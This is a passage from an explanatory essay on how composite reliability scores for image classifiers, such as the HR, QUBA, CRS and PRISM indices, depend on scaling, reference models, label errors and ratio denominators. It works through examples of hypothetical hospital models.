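With only two models, min-max scaling gives the better one 1 and the worse one 0 on each measurement, however small the gap. Model A gets 1 on three measurements and Model B gets 1 on the other two. When Model C is added, it gets the 0 for accuracy, calibration and OOD detection, because it is the worst of the three on each. Model B's scaled accuracy rises from 0 to 0.77 because its accuracy is much closer to Model A's than to Model C's.

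Under mean rank, the reversal happens because Model C ranks between Models A and B on distribution shift and on attacks. This moves Model A from second to third on both measurements, while Model B's ranks all stay the same.

The plain average of a model's five scores doesn't change when new models are added, because it depends only on those scores. A QUBA score doesn't change either, because it uses fixed constants. Standardizing alone would not be enough to keep scores the same, as the third row shows.

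Fixed constants keep the ranking stable, but they don't determine which ranking is right. If the hospital fixes the ends of the min-max scale before it tests Model C, Model A stays ahead of Model B by 0.60 to 0.40. If it fixes them afterwards, Model B stays ahead by 0.86 to 0.60.

### How well does the fixed QUBA scale hold up?

Hesse and colleagues checked whether their constants depend on which models they collected. They drew 100 of the 326 models at random, recalculated the means and standard deviations, and ranked all 326 models with the new constants. They did this five times. The average rank correlation between the five rankings was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

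A correlation of 0.97 is a good result for the list as a whole but less reassuring for individual places. If it is Spearman's correlation, which the study uses elsewhere, a model's place among the 326 could typically differ by about 23 (root-mean-square) between two rankings. The third- to seventh-placed models have scores between 0.93 and 0.96, so a small change in the constants could easily reorder them.

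All five samples also came from the same collection, so the test shows how much the constants vary with the choice of models from that collection, but not how well they will suit future models. The collection runs from AlexNet (2012) to SigLIP2 (2025). As newer models appear, a score of 0 will still mean average for models up to 2025, rather than average for current models. Old scores will remain valid, but the spread among old models will still determine how much a difference between new models on each measurement counts.

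I'd expect this to matter most for parameters, where every extra 43 million costs a model 0.17 points, with no limit.

SigLIP2-l/16, a model trained on pictures with captions, is above average on seven of the nine measurements but has the lowest score of the 326 models, −3.45. Its 882 million parameters subtract about 3.2 points and its calibration error about 2.1. A large version of the DINOv2 model matches EVA02-B/14 on accuracy and beats it on all three kinds of robustness, but scores only 0.52 because its 310 million parameters subtract about a point. A logarithmic scale, on which each doubling in size lowers the score by the same amount, would reduce this effect.

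Leaving out the extreme models also makes the standard deviations smaller. The excluded models still get scores, so they end up more standard deviations from the mean. The effect was large when Hesse and colleagues replaced their own two attacks with AutoAttack, the package that Corso and colleagues used. Nearly all ordinary models then scored close to zero. The mean for adversarial robustness fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03, which put a model with 0.72 more than 22 standard deviations above the mean.

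The top five places then all went to models trained on attacked images. The new leader had a below-average accuracy of 0.76 and got about 1.26 of its 1.45 points from adversarial robustness, despite its weight of 1/3. Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark and add that a lower weight would fix the problem. But the result also shows that, with standardized scores, the few models that pass a test can dominate the ranking when most models fail it.

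Suppose the program that ignores the image gives the same answer for every ImageNet picture and assigns each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. The HR formula would give it 0.70, not far below Model A. Under QUBA, its accuracy of 0.1% lowers its score by about 4.4 points. Much of that is offset by its perfect calibration, tiny size and excellent class balance, since its accuracy is zero on all classes but one. With the rounded constants, its score is between −1 and −2. That is far below an average model, as it should be, but above SigLIP2-l/16, which classifies 82% of the pictures correctly.

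The published constants describe ImageNet models, so the hospital couldn't use them for brain scans. Hesse and colleagues estimate that retraining all 326 models on another dataset would take about 136 days of computing, even at ten hours per model.

### Scaling against a single reference

Using a single reference model takes much less work. If the hospital divides Model A's five scores from the three-model example by Model B's and averages the ratios, Model A gets 0.87 and Model B, as the reference, gets 1. With Model A as the reference, Model B gets 1.64. The gap is far larger with Model A as the reference because its adversarial robustness is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a ratio of 4.3. A property on which the reference model does badly can therefore dominate the average. The geometric mean of the ratios avoids this and puts Model B ahead by a factor of 1.32 whichever model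 is the reference.

The reference can also be the best published result on each task. In *Plex* (2022), Tran, Liu and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford tested image and text models on ten types of task over 40 datasets, including calibration, detection of unknown classes and learning from a few examples. For some tasks, they charted their models' results next to the best published ones. The comparison was demanding because the best result usually came from a model specialized for that task, while Tran and colleagues wanted one model that did well on every task without adjustment. Such a reference dates quickly because it changes whenever someone publishes a better result.

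### Scaling against a fixed panel

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, use a panel of 15 reference models instead of one. The models are encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. A simple classifier then learns to make the diagnosis from those numbers. The tasks involve skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and there are four measurements:

- Discrimination is the AUROC for telling the known conditions apart, so it has nothing to do with foreign inputs.
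- Calibration is the ECE with 15 confidence groups.
- Label efficiency is the share of its full AUROC that an encoder keeps when the classifier learns from only 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the labelled images, averaged over the four.
- Robustness depends on the average and the worst loss of AUROC under image faults such as blur and noise. For chest X-rays it also includes the loss at another institution.

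Lin and colleagues put each measurement on a min-max scale whose ends come from the panel and stay fixed. A later encoder that falls outside the scale gets 0 or 1. The Clinical Reliability Score (CRS) then combines three quantities:

CRS = 0.60 × D + 0.25 × S + 0.15 × W

- D is the share of the other panel members that the encoder dominates, meaning that it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one.
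- S is closeness to a perfect profile. The tester takes each scaled measurement's shortfall from 1, squares it, averages the squares and subtracts the result from 1.
- W is the lowest of the scaled measurements.

On the hospital's five properties, with Models A, B and C as the panel, Model B dominates Model C but not Model A, so its D is 0.5. Its S is 0.96 and its W is 0.67, which gives it a CRS of 0.64. Model A dominates neither of the others and is worst on two properties, so its D and W are both 0. Its S is 0.60, so its CRS is 0.15. If the hospital had fixed the panel before testing Model C, Model A would have led Model B by 0.15 to 0.10.

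Lin and colleagues measured how much scores shift when the panel changes. In 30 trials, they started with 12 encoders and added the other three. When they recalculated the scale each time, the scores of the encoders already in the panel moved by 0.053 on average and by 0.167 at most. With a fixed panel, those scores by definition did not move. The average shift is much larger than the 0.002 gap at the top of the final ranking between PanDerm, a specialist skin encoder (0.703), and MedSigLIP, a general medical encoder (0.701).

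The choice of panel affected the ranking less. With random panels of ten encoders, the ranking agreed with the original on about 95% of pairs, and the top three were mostly the same. However, as in QUBA's test, the smaller panels all came from the original one. Lin and colleagues recommend defining a new reference if new encoders keep scoring beyond the ends of the scale.

A CRS is also hard to interpret without knowing its panel. PanDerm scores 0.583 on skin lesions, 0.685 on retinal photographs and 0.346 on chest X-rays, but 0.703 overall, which is higher than all three. This is possible because each task has its own reference and the overall score uses a different one.

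The main result is that 21 of the 105 possible pairs of encoders change order when ranked by the CRS instead of AUROC alone. PanDerm rises from fourth to first, and CheXzero, an encoder specialized for chest X-rays, rises from eleventh to fifth. CheXzero's score covers only two of the three tasks, however, because it had no retinal test. When Lin and colleagues resampled their repeated runs 10,000 times, PanDerm came first in 66% of the samples and MedSigLIP in 34%. They therefore report a leading group of PanDerm, MedSigLIP and MedGemma rather than a single winner.

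The ranking carried over only partly to new data. Lin and colleagues left out one task at a time and compared the ranking from the remaining tasks with the ranking on the missing one. The correlations were 0.55 for skin lesions, 0.71 for retinal photographs and 0.27 for chest X-rays, and the classifier predicted to rank first never did. Plain AUROC on the original chest X-rays predicted AUROC at the other institution better than the CRS did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.53 respectively. Lin and colleagues therefore present the CRS as a summary of results on a stated set of tests, not as a forecast for other tasks.

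## How should accuracy be scaled when every model is near the ceiling?

If every model in a comparison gets between 90% and 97% of the images right, accuracy has little effect on a plain average. The best and worst models differ by 0.07 in accuracy, which at a weight of 0.2 changes the HR score by 0.014. Model B's lead on adversarial robustness adds 0.068 to its HR score. Yet a model with 97% accuracy makes 70% fewer errors than one with 90%, which may matter a great deal to a hospital.

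Corso and colleagues met this problem on Camelyon17, the lymph-node task, where every model scored above 0.7. For this task alone, they stretched the scale so that an accuracy of 0.7 becomes 0 and an accuracy of 1 stays at 1:

Property score = (accuracy − 0.7) ÷ 0.3

One percentage point of accuracy now adds 0.033 to the property score instead of 0.01, so accuracy counts 3.3 times as much, although its stated weight is still 0.2. The models rank as they would if Corso and colleagues had kept plain accuracy and given it 45% of the total weight, with about 14% for each of the other four properties.

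### The stretched scale applied to Models A and B

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| Stretched accuracy | 0.867 | 0.667 |
| HR score with plain accuracy | 0.744 | 0.770 |
| HR score with stretched accuracy | 0.725 | 0.724 |

Model A is now ahead by less than 0.002, though neither model has changed. Model A leads if the lower end of the scale is 0.69, but Model B leads if it is 0.68. It is hard to imagine a medical reason for preferring one value to the other.

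Stretching also doesn't make the models easier to distinguish, because it multiplies the sampling error by the same factor. If each model is tested on its own random draw of 1,024 scans, the accuracy gap of 0.06 has a 95% margin of about 0.022. This uncertainty in accuracy alone produces a margin of 0.004 on the HR score before stretching and 0.015 afterwards. The latter is about nine times Model A's lead.

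The same thing happens in rankings of countries. In *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024) kept the data and weights of two published indices, one on the environment and one on the digital economy, but changed the ends of the scales. The rankings changed markedly. They conclude that a criterion with a narrow scale gets extra weight, so scaling and weighting aren't independent steps. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) also warns that stretching an indicator whose values lie close together can increase its effect on the total.

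The tester may want accuracy to carry extra weight. But if all the models are about equally accurate, a buyer can reasonably choose between them on something else, which is a reason to leave the accuracy scores as they are. The choice depends on how much harm the remaining errors do, and the bunching of the scores doesn't show that. A tester who thinks the errors do a lot of harm could assign accuracy a larger weight in the formula, where readers would see it.

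Stretching the accuracy scale for only one of the three tasks also makes the tasks harder to compare. A gain of three percentage points in accuracy adds 0.006 to the HR score on the wildlife photos and 0.020 on Camelyon17. Corso and colleagues average the gains in HR score over the three tasks when they summarize training methods, so the same accuracy gain counts for more on Camelyon17.

### Does the stretched accuracy also enter the two ratios?

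In-distribution accuracy is also the denominator of the scores for distribution-shift robustness and adversarial robustness. Corso and colleagues don't state whether they divided by the plain or the stretched accuracy on Camelyon17. For Models A and B, it makes a large difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift ratio, plain denominator | 0.875 | 0.867 |
| Shift ratio, stretched denominator | 0.969 | 1.170 |
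| Attack ratio, plain denominator | 0.104 | 0.444 |
| Attack ratio, stretched denominator | 0.115 | 0.600 |
| HR score, plain denominators | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| HR score, stretched denominators | 0.746 | 0.815 |

Stretching the denominators puts Model B well ahead again because its accuracy is lower. Its denominator shrinks more than Model A's, so its ratios rise more.

Corso and colleagues probably divided by the plain accuracy. If they had divided by the stretched accuracy, a shift ratio of 1 would no longer mean that accuracy stays the same. A model with an accuracy of 0.71 on familiar patches and 0.65 on shifted ones would get a shift ratio of 19.5, and a model with exactly 0.7 on familiar patches would have no ratio, because the denominator would be zero. Stretching the numerators as well wouldn't help, because Model B's accuracy of 0.40 under attack would become −1. Anyone comparing a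 new Camelyon17 model with theirs can check their published code to see which accuracy it divides by.

### What other scales assume about the last few points

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Changes that count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.96 | 0.90 | each further correct image |
| Corrected for chance, two equal classes | 0.92 | 0.80 | each further correct image, at double the value |
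| Share of Model B's errors removed | 0.60 | 0 | each further error removed, as a share of Model B's errors |
| Log-odds | 3.18 | 2.20 | near the ceiling, each halving of the errors |

With plain accuracy, making ten fewer errors in 1,000 scans raises the score by the same amount whether the model goes from 100 errors to 90 or from 20 to 10. This suits the hospital if every missed tumour does about the same harm.

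Cutting the error rate from 10% to 4% removes 60% of errors, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.4%. But the first change spares 60 patients in 1,000 a wrong answer, while the second spares six. Comparing each model with its predecessor by percentage reduction in errors assumes that equal percentage cuts are equally valuable. That can make sense for a system that runs until it makes a mistake and then needs a person to step in. Model B, with a 10% error rate, would run for 10 scans on average between errors, and Model A, with 4%, would run for 25.

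If the reference model is fixed, the share of errors removed is just a stretched accuracy scale. Compared with a model that gets 30 scans in a hundred wrong, Model A removes 26 of the 30 errors, or 0.867, which is its score on the Camelyon17 scale. Correction for chance works the same way, with a guesser as the reference:

Chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Suppose the hospital's scans show two equally common tumour types, so that a guesser gets half of them right. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0, Model A gets 0.92 for accuracy and Model B gets 0.80, and Model B still leads on the HR score, 0.750 to 0.736. The assumption that guessing should score 0 is easy to accept. It also lowers the accuracy score of the program that ignores the image, from the earlier example, from 0.5 to 0.

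With many classes, the correction depends on what counts as guessing. Picking one of the 182 wildlife classes at random is right about 0.5% of the time, so correcting for it changes almost nothing, but a program that always answers "empty" is right for about 35% of the photos.

The log-odds scale uses the natural logarithm of correct answers divided by errors, ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). Model B has nine correct answers for every error, which gives 2.20, and Model A has 24, which gives 3.18. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% adds about 18 times as much on this scale as raising it from 50% to 51%. Someone who uses this scale assumes that the last errors are by far the most valuable to remove.

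Log-odds also have no upper limit, since a perfect model scores infinity. The tester therefore has to choose a limit before averaging log-odds with the other properties, and this choice can decide which model wins. If the scale runs from 0.7 to 0.99 accuracy, Model A leads on the HR score by 0.676 to 0.662, but if it runs up to 0.999, Model B leads by 0.635 to 0.629.

Standardizing accuracy, as the QUBA score does, is awkward near the ceiling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)*, a study of language-model benchmarks, uses the standard deviation among models of about the same age to measure how well a benchmark still separates them, and calls the benchmark saturated when it approaches zero. Standardizing afresh on each new group of models divides by this standard deviation, so a percentage point of accuracy counts for more as the test becomes less informative. If every model in a group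 had a true accuracy of 0.96 and was tested on its own random draw of 1,024 images, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.006. Standardizing would then turn a chance difference of 0.6 percentage points into a whole unit.

### Where should the ends of the scale come from?

Corso and colleagues based the lower end of the Camelyon17 scale on their own collection of models. If the weakest one had scored just above 0.85, the same reasoning would have put the lower end at 0.85, and each point would have counted 6.7 times as much as on the plain scale. The weakest model may also have been weak by chance, because they chose their own models' training settings at random to save computing time and kept the models whose settings turned out badly.

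A task requirement is a better basis for the lower end of the accuracy scale, because it doesn't change when somebody adds or drops a model. Suppose the hospital decides that a classifier below 85% accuracy is useless to its doctors. With 0.85 as the lower end, Model A gets 0.733 for accuracy and Model B gets 0.333, and Model A leads on the HR score by 0.698 to 0.657.

Even then, averaging undermines the requirement. A model with 80% accuracy would get −0.333, which takes only 0.067 off its HR score, and good calibration could make up for that. If 85% is the minimum, the hospital should exclude the model before calculating any average. The hospital still has to decide separately how much each point above the minimum is worth. Corso and colleagues suggest that researchers build whole systems for realistic problems and use them to work out what each component needs to achieve.

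The upper end of the accuracy scale is usually 1, which assumes that a perfect score is possible. One alternative is to estimate the ceiling from the results, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does by fitting growth curves to the best scores over time. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For HumanEval, a programming test, the fitted ceiling is 104%, which no model can reach. A curve can't show where the ceiling is until the scores begin to level off, and even then it can't show whether the limit comes from the test or from the current models.

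*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a stricter definition of saturation, in which the top models, normally the best five, must be statistically indistinguishable and also close to a ceiling inferred from the data. But according to the paper, reliable estimates of the ceiling and the noise are rarely available, so it is often hard to tell a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has merely stalled.

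### Wrong labels as a ceiling

Labelling problems are one cause of the ceiling on ImageNet, and researchers have now measured them directly. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show no object from the 1,000 classes. The annotators traced one photo, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a biologist in Utah; the snake is really a sidewinder, a near-identical species.

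Some models score above 88%, although that might seem to be the limit. On the 48,114 images that show at least one valid class, a classifier that always named something in the picture would match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, from the same family as the model with the highest QUBA score, matches them 91.33% of the time, yet judged by the new labels, it is right for only 91.38% of these images.

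EVA-02 can get so close because it repeats many of the wrong labels. It matches the original label on about 43,940 images. Among the images whose original label is correct, it gets 42,570 right by the new labels, so at least 1,370 of the matches must come from the 4,150 images that show a valid class but carry the wrong label. EVA-02 therefore gives the wrong original answer for at least 33% of these mislabelled images, and a correct answer for about 34%. This is probably because people collected the training labels in much the same way, so the model learned some of the same confusions.

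*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines the 1,892 validation images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers in its main comparison get wrong. Of those with a clear verdict under the new labels, 61% are mislabelled, another 26% are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects, and only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that no model recognizes.

Near the top of ImageNet, a model gains the last points of accuracy largely by matching wrong labels. This is a serious objection to log-odds and to any other scale that gives those points the most weight. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where Guo puts the share of wrong labels at 0.8%.

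Wrong labels can also change which of two models leads. DINOv3 beats SigLIP2 by 86.5% to 85.8% on the original labels, but SigLIP2 leads by 88.4% to 87.7% on the new ones. Part of the change comes from a more lenient rule, under which Volkov and colleagues accept any class present in an image. But stretching the accuracy scale would have enlarged DINOv3's lead on the original labels, even though that lead depends on how people labelled the images.

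A tester who sets the upper end at the label ceiling also needs to know where that ceiling is, and estimates differ even for ImageNet. Guo counts 11.1% wrong labels with the new annotations and 15.7% with a relabelling from 2020. The two sets of labels agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

Test sets for changed conditions probably have lower ceilings. Volkov and colleagues examined images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2, give the same answer. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the shared answer is wrong 4.7% of the time by the new labels. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, it conflicts with the given label 13.4% of the time. They attribute the difference to wrong labels, which would mean at least 2,861 of the 50,889 drawings are mislabelled. This assumes the models are as reliable on drawings as on photos, which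 is doubtful, so the true number could be lower.

The evidence for Camelyon17 is thinner. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (2024) re-examined the slides behind the dataset and found missing annotations, blurred boundaries and poor staining. Patches from a tumour that nobody outlined would probably be labelled "tumour-free". But the paper dealt with whole-slide diagnosis, so it doesn't give an accuracy ceiling for the small patches that Corso and colleagues used.

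A small share of wrong labels is enough to upset the comparison between Models A and B. Suppose 30 of the hospital's 1,000 test scans have the wrong label. Model A disagrees with 40 labels and Model B with 100:

| Answers on the 30 mislabelled scans | Model A's real errors | Model B's real errors | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 10 | 70 | 86% |
| Both models repeat the wrong label | 70 | 130 | 46% |
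| Model A repeats the wrong label, Model B is right | 70 | 70 | 0% |

In the last case the two models are equally accurate, and Model A's lead of six percentage points comes entirely from the labels. No choice of scale can correct that, but the hospital can check for it without relabelling every scan. When both models agree with a scan's label, they have given the same answer, so they are either both right or both wrong, and the scan can't affect which model is really more accurate. A specialist only needs to re-examine the scans on which at least one model disagrees with the label, of which there are at most 140.

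## What changes when shifted and attacked accuracy are divided by in-distribution accuracy?

Corso and colleagues divide by in-distribution accuracy to separate robustness from general performance. For attacks, the ratio is the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. Model A classifies 960 of 1,000 scans correctly and keeps 100 of those correct answers under attack, so its ratio is 100/960. The 40 scans it gets wrong without an attack already lower its in-distribution accuracy, and the ratio doesn't count them a second time.

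Scans from another hospital show different patients, so a classifier's answers can't be compared image by image, and the argument for dividing has to be statistical. It rests on the nearly linear relationship between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) called "accuracy on the line". Where this relationship holds, shifted accuracy largely repeats in-distribution accuracy, so a composite that included both would count much the same thing twice.

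### When does shifted accuracy follow in-distribution accuracy?

The pattern doesn't hold on Camelyon17, where Corso and colleagues found the models much more scattered than on their other two tasks, as Miller and colleagues had found before.

The pattern can fail completely if the labels change meaning. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight pre-trained networks for tissue images by training a simple classifier on each network's output. In one test, a classifier that had learned to tell tumour from normal lymph-node tissue had to separate two kinds of polyp. All eight networks had an average AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance, across four such transfers. One of them, UNI, fell from 0.954 on familiar data to 0.49 after transfer. The shifts in the HR score keep the classes the same, so classifiers shouldn't fail this badly on them.

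Researchers usually test for the pattern with R², the share of variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, uses R² and also plots macro F1, because accuracy may not reveal a change in how common the classes are. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) covers 3,000 network designs and instead calculates rank correlations between in-distribution and shifted accuracy on eight datasets.

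A high R² or rank correlation is still not enough to justify dividing. The ratio removes the effect of general performance only if the line passes through zero, so that shifted accuracy is proportional to in-distribution accuracy. Suppose the classifiers at the hospital follow this line:

Shifted accuracy = 1.5 × in-distribution accuracy − 0.62

A model on the trend line with 96% in-distribution accuracy gets 82% on shifted scans, a ratio of 0.854. Another model on the line, with 90% in-distribution accuracy, gets 73%, a ratio of 0.811. The more accurate model has the higher ratio even though both do exactly as well as the trend predicts.

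Public ImageNet models show the same thing. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, report the average share of ordinary accuracy that models keep under natural shifts such as sketches. These are the models in their main table that learned without captions and have an accuracy above 50%:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0.32 |
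| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 0.42 |
| RN-152-SimCLR | 81.0% | 0.58 |
| ViT-L-16 | 85.2% | 0.66 |
| SEER | 85.8% | 0.68 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4% | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 0.81 |

The ratio rises with accuracy at every step, so dividing hasn't removed the connection between them. Accuracy may not be the cause, though, because the more accurate models also tended to learn from far more images. Among the 326 models Hesse and colleagues studied, accuracy also correlates positively with all three robustness ratios (rank correlations of 0.62 for corrupted images, 0.44 for attacks and 0.35 for restyled images).

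### Different measures of robustness on the same two models

The simplest alternative to the ratio is the difference between in-distribution and shifted accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who introduced the standard image corruptions, proposed the relative corruption error, which divides a model's rise in error by the rise for a reference model. Effective robustness, from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), is the amount by which shifted accuracy lies above or below the trend line. A tester could divide the error rates instead of the accuracies.

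Model A's accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.84 and Model B's from 0.90 to 0.78. The relative corruption error in the table is based on an assumed reference model whose accuracy falls by 0.30 on every shift, and effective robustness is based on the hospital's trend line.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Two models tie if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of accuracies | 0.875 | 0.867 | they lose the same share of their accuracy |
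| Drop in accuracy (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.12 | they lose the same number of percentage points |
| Relative corruption error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.40 | their drops are the same multiple of the reference's |
| Effective robustness | +0.02 | +0.05 | they are equally far above or below the trend |
| Ratio of errors (lower is better) | 4.0 | 2.2 | their errors grow by the same factor |

Model A wins on one measure, Model B wins on two, and they tie on the other two. The measures define "equally robust" differently, and none of them is wrong. Oddly, though, the winner changes when the tester divides errors instead of correct answers, even though both describe the same scans.

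Effective robustness depends on the other models in the comparison, because they determine the trend line. Model A is 0.06 ahead of Model B on both familiar and shifted scans, so Model B scores higher if the trend line's slope is above 1, and Model A scores higher if it is below 1. The relative corruption error depends on the reference model. If the reference lost 0.45 at the third hospital, where Model A does worst, and 0.10 on each of the other two shifts, Model A would do better, with an error of 0.47 against Model B's 0.79. Hesse and colleagues depart from Hendrycks and Dietterich by using the plain ratio for corrupted images, to match their other robustness measurements.

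The choice of measure matters less when one model is clearly better. Corso and colleagues cite an experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, who blended the weights of a pre-trained model with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, blending raised in-distribution accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1% and average accuracy under five shifts from 68.6% to 77.4%. The ratio therefore rose from 0.80 to 0.89, the drop shrank from 17.6 to 9.7 points, and the shifted error rate fell from 2.3 to 1.8 times the in-distribution error rate.

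### Why the HR score can fall when accuracy rises

In-distribution accuracy appears three times in the HR score, once as a property score and twice as a denominator. Suppose a developer raises it from 0.70 to 0.80 while shifted accuracy stays at 0.60, accuracy under attack stays at 0.30, and calibration and OOD detection don't change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.700 | 0.800 |
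| Shift ratio | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Attack ratio | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| Sum | 1.986 | 1.925 |
| Contribution to the HR score | 0.397 | 0.385 |

The new model is better on familiar images and no worse on anything else, yet its HR score is 0.012 lower.

To see when this happens, let *a* be in-distribution accuracy, *s* mean shifted accuracy and *t* accuracy under attack. The three property scores add up to:

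*a* + (*s* + *t*) ÷ *a*

The rate of change with respect to *a* is 1 − (*s* + *t*) ÷ *a*², so a small gain in accuracy lowers the HR score whenever *s* + *t* is greater than *a*², or equivalently, whenever the two ratios add up to more than the accuracy. In the example, the score keeps falling until accuracy reaches about 0.95. With perfect accuracy on familiar images, the model would still score 0.017 less than it did at 0.70.

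The condition holds for both hospital models. Model B's ratios add up to 1.31, well above its accuracy of 0.90. If its accuracy rose to 0.96 and nothing else changed, its HR score would fall from 0.770 to 0.766. Model A's ratios add up to 0.98, just above its accuracy of 0.96, so its score hardly depends on accuracy. If its accuracy alone fell to 0.90, it would make 60 more errors in every 1,000 familiar scans, but its HR score would rise from 0.744 to 0.745.

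A hospital that calculates an HR score has no reason to prefer the old model, which makes more errors on the hospital's own scans and just as many elsewhere. One possible defence of the division is that a wider gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy may mean that the model has learned the quirks of one scanner. A hospital that tested such a model only on its own scans would be too optimistic about how it works elsewhere, but calculating an HR score already requires measuring the shifted accuracy.

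The defect also occurs only when a gain in in-distribution accuracy carries over poorly to shifted data. In the example, the HR score would stay level if shifted accuracy rose from 0.60 to about 0.65, half as much as in-distribution accuracy. Shifted accuracy would rise by more than this if it followed a steep linear relationship with in-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The score is therefore most likely to mislead when a developer tunes a model to one source of images.

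Replacing the ratio with another relative measure doesn't help. If the property scores were 1 minus the drop in accuracy, the same improvement would lower the HR score by 0.020, because higher accuracy would raise one component of the score and lower two. Effective robustness subtracts the trend's prediction, which rises with accuracy, so it causes the same problem when the trend is steep.

Using undivided accuracies avoids this defect, and the improvement would then raise the score by 0.020. Model B would still lead Model A, but by 0.744 to 0.736 instead of 0.770 to 0.744, so more than two-thirds of its original lead comes from the division. The drawback is that a generally accurate model would get credit for the same strength more than once, which Corso and colleagues wanted to avoid. That seems a smaller fault than a score that can fall when a model improves.

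A geometric mean of the three property scores would always have this defect. Their product is *a* × (*s* ÷ *a*) × (*t* ÷ *a*), which simplifies to *s* × *t* ÷ *a*, so higher in-distribution accuracy lowers the result when *s* and *t* stay the same. In the example, the geometric mean falls from 0.636 to 0.608.

The QUBA score also uses ratios, but for its average model it doesn't fall when only in-distribution accuracy rises. Raising that model's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81, with its accuracy on attacked, corrupted and restyled images unchanged, adds 0.056 points for accuracy and subtracts 0.005 through the three ratios. The gain is larger because accuracy has three times the weight of each ratio, and because the models differ so little in accuracy that 0.01 is a third of a standard deviation. A tester who changed the weights or the set of models would need to check this result again.

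### The PRISM index and the term that cancels

Koyun combines three measurements by multiplying them:

Composite Reliability Index = AUROC × (1 − ECE) × (transfer AUROC ÷ AUROC)

The AUROC here measures how well the classifier separates the known classes. Koyun measures the ECE after temperature scaling, which makes all the model's confidences more or less extreme by one common factor. The last term is an average over several transfers from one dataset to another and can be at most 1.

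Koyun chose multiplication so that a model with a very low value on one property couldn't get a high index. But AUROC appears once as a factor and once as a denominator, so it largely cancels:

Composite Reliability Index ≈ (1 − ECE) × transfer AUROC

With accuracies in place of AUROCs, Model A would get 0.96 × 0.88 × 0.875, or 0.739. This equals its average shifted accuracy of 0.84 multiplied by 0.88 for calibration. Any in-distribution accuracy from 0.84 to 1 would give the same index. Below 0.84, the ratio would stay at its maximum of 1, so the index would fall as in-distribution accuracy fell.

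Multiplying UNI's published AUROC of 0.954 by its average ratio of 0.52 gives about 0.50, almost the same as its transfer AUROC of 0.49. UNI comes last on the index when its classifier is trained on all the labelled images, while CLIP, a general vision-language model, comes fourth despite having the lowest AUROC on five of the six datasets.

The cancellation isn't exact. The index covers six datasets, but the original transfers use only four of them. For two of those four, the denominator is an average AUROC over seven or nine tissue classes, while the numerator is a two-class AUROC.

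Still, it probably explains most of the rank correlations that Koyun reports, 0.79 with transfer AUROC and 0.29 with in-distribution AUROC. These are Kendall correlations, which compare how two measures order each pair of models. Eight models form 28 pairs. If there are no ties, the index orders 25 pairs the same way as transfer AUROC, but only 18 the same way as in-distribution AUROC. A random order would match 14 on average.

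Koyun acknowledges that the ratio partly rewards models with weak in-distribution performance, and therefore reports the three measurements separately. Other ways of combining them gave fairly similar rankings, which makes sense because they all use the same ratio.

Koyun also tested transfers between the five hospitals in Camelyon17, where the labels keep their meaning. There the index correlated at 0.71 with in-distribution AUROC and 0.93 with transfer AUROC. Koyun concludes that the ratio had favoured weak models only because the original transfers were near chance.

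However, both tests use the same formula, so the same cancellation occurs in both. A simpler explanation for the better agreement is that the two AUROCs ranked the models almost identically on Camelyon17. The reported correlations imply that they disagreed on only three to five of the 28 pairs of models. Even an index that ignored in-distribution AUROC would therefore agree with it quite well.

This trend is also much clearer than the one Corso and colleagues found on Camelyon17. They tested fully trained networks, while Koyun left the pre-trained networks unchanged, trained only a simple classifier, and averaged over 20 pairs of hospitals. Any of these differences could matter, so whether accuracy on the line holds may depend on the models and the test as well as the images.

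### How much of the gain of vision-language models is real?

Vision-language models learn from captioned pictures and can classify an image by matching it to class names. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of them with standard models built on the same kinds of network. On restyled images such as sketches, the average ratio was 1.00 for the vision-language models and 0.56 for the standard ones. But the vision-language models had lower ordinary accuracy, 0.74 against 0.81, so part of their higher ratio comes from a smaller denominator.

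Multiplying each ratio by in-distribution accuracy gives only a rough estimate of the original shifted or attacked accuracy, because the product of two averages isn't the average of the products.

| | Standard models | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Restyled images, ratio | 0.56 | 1.00 |
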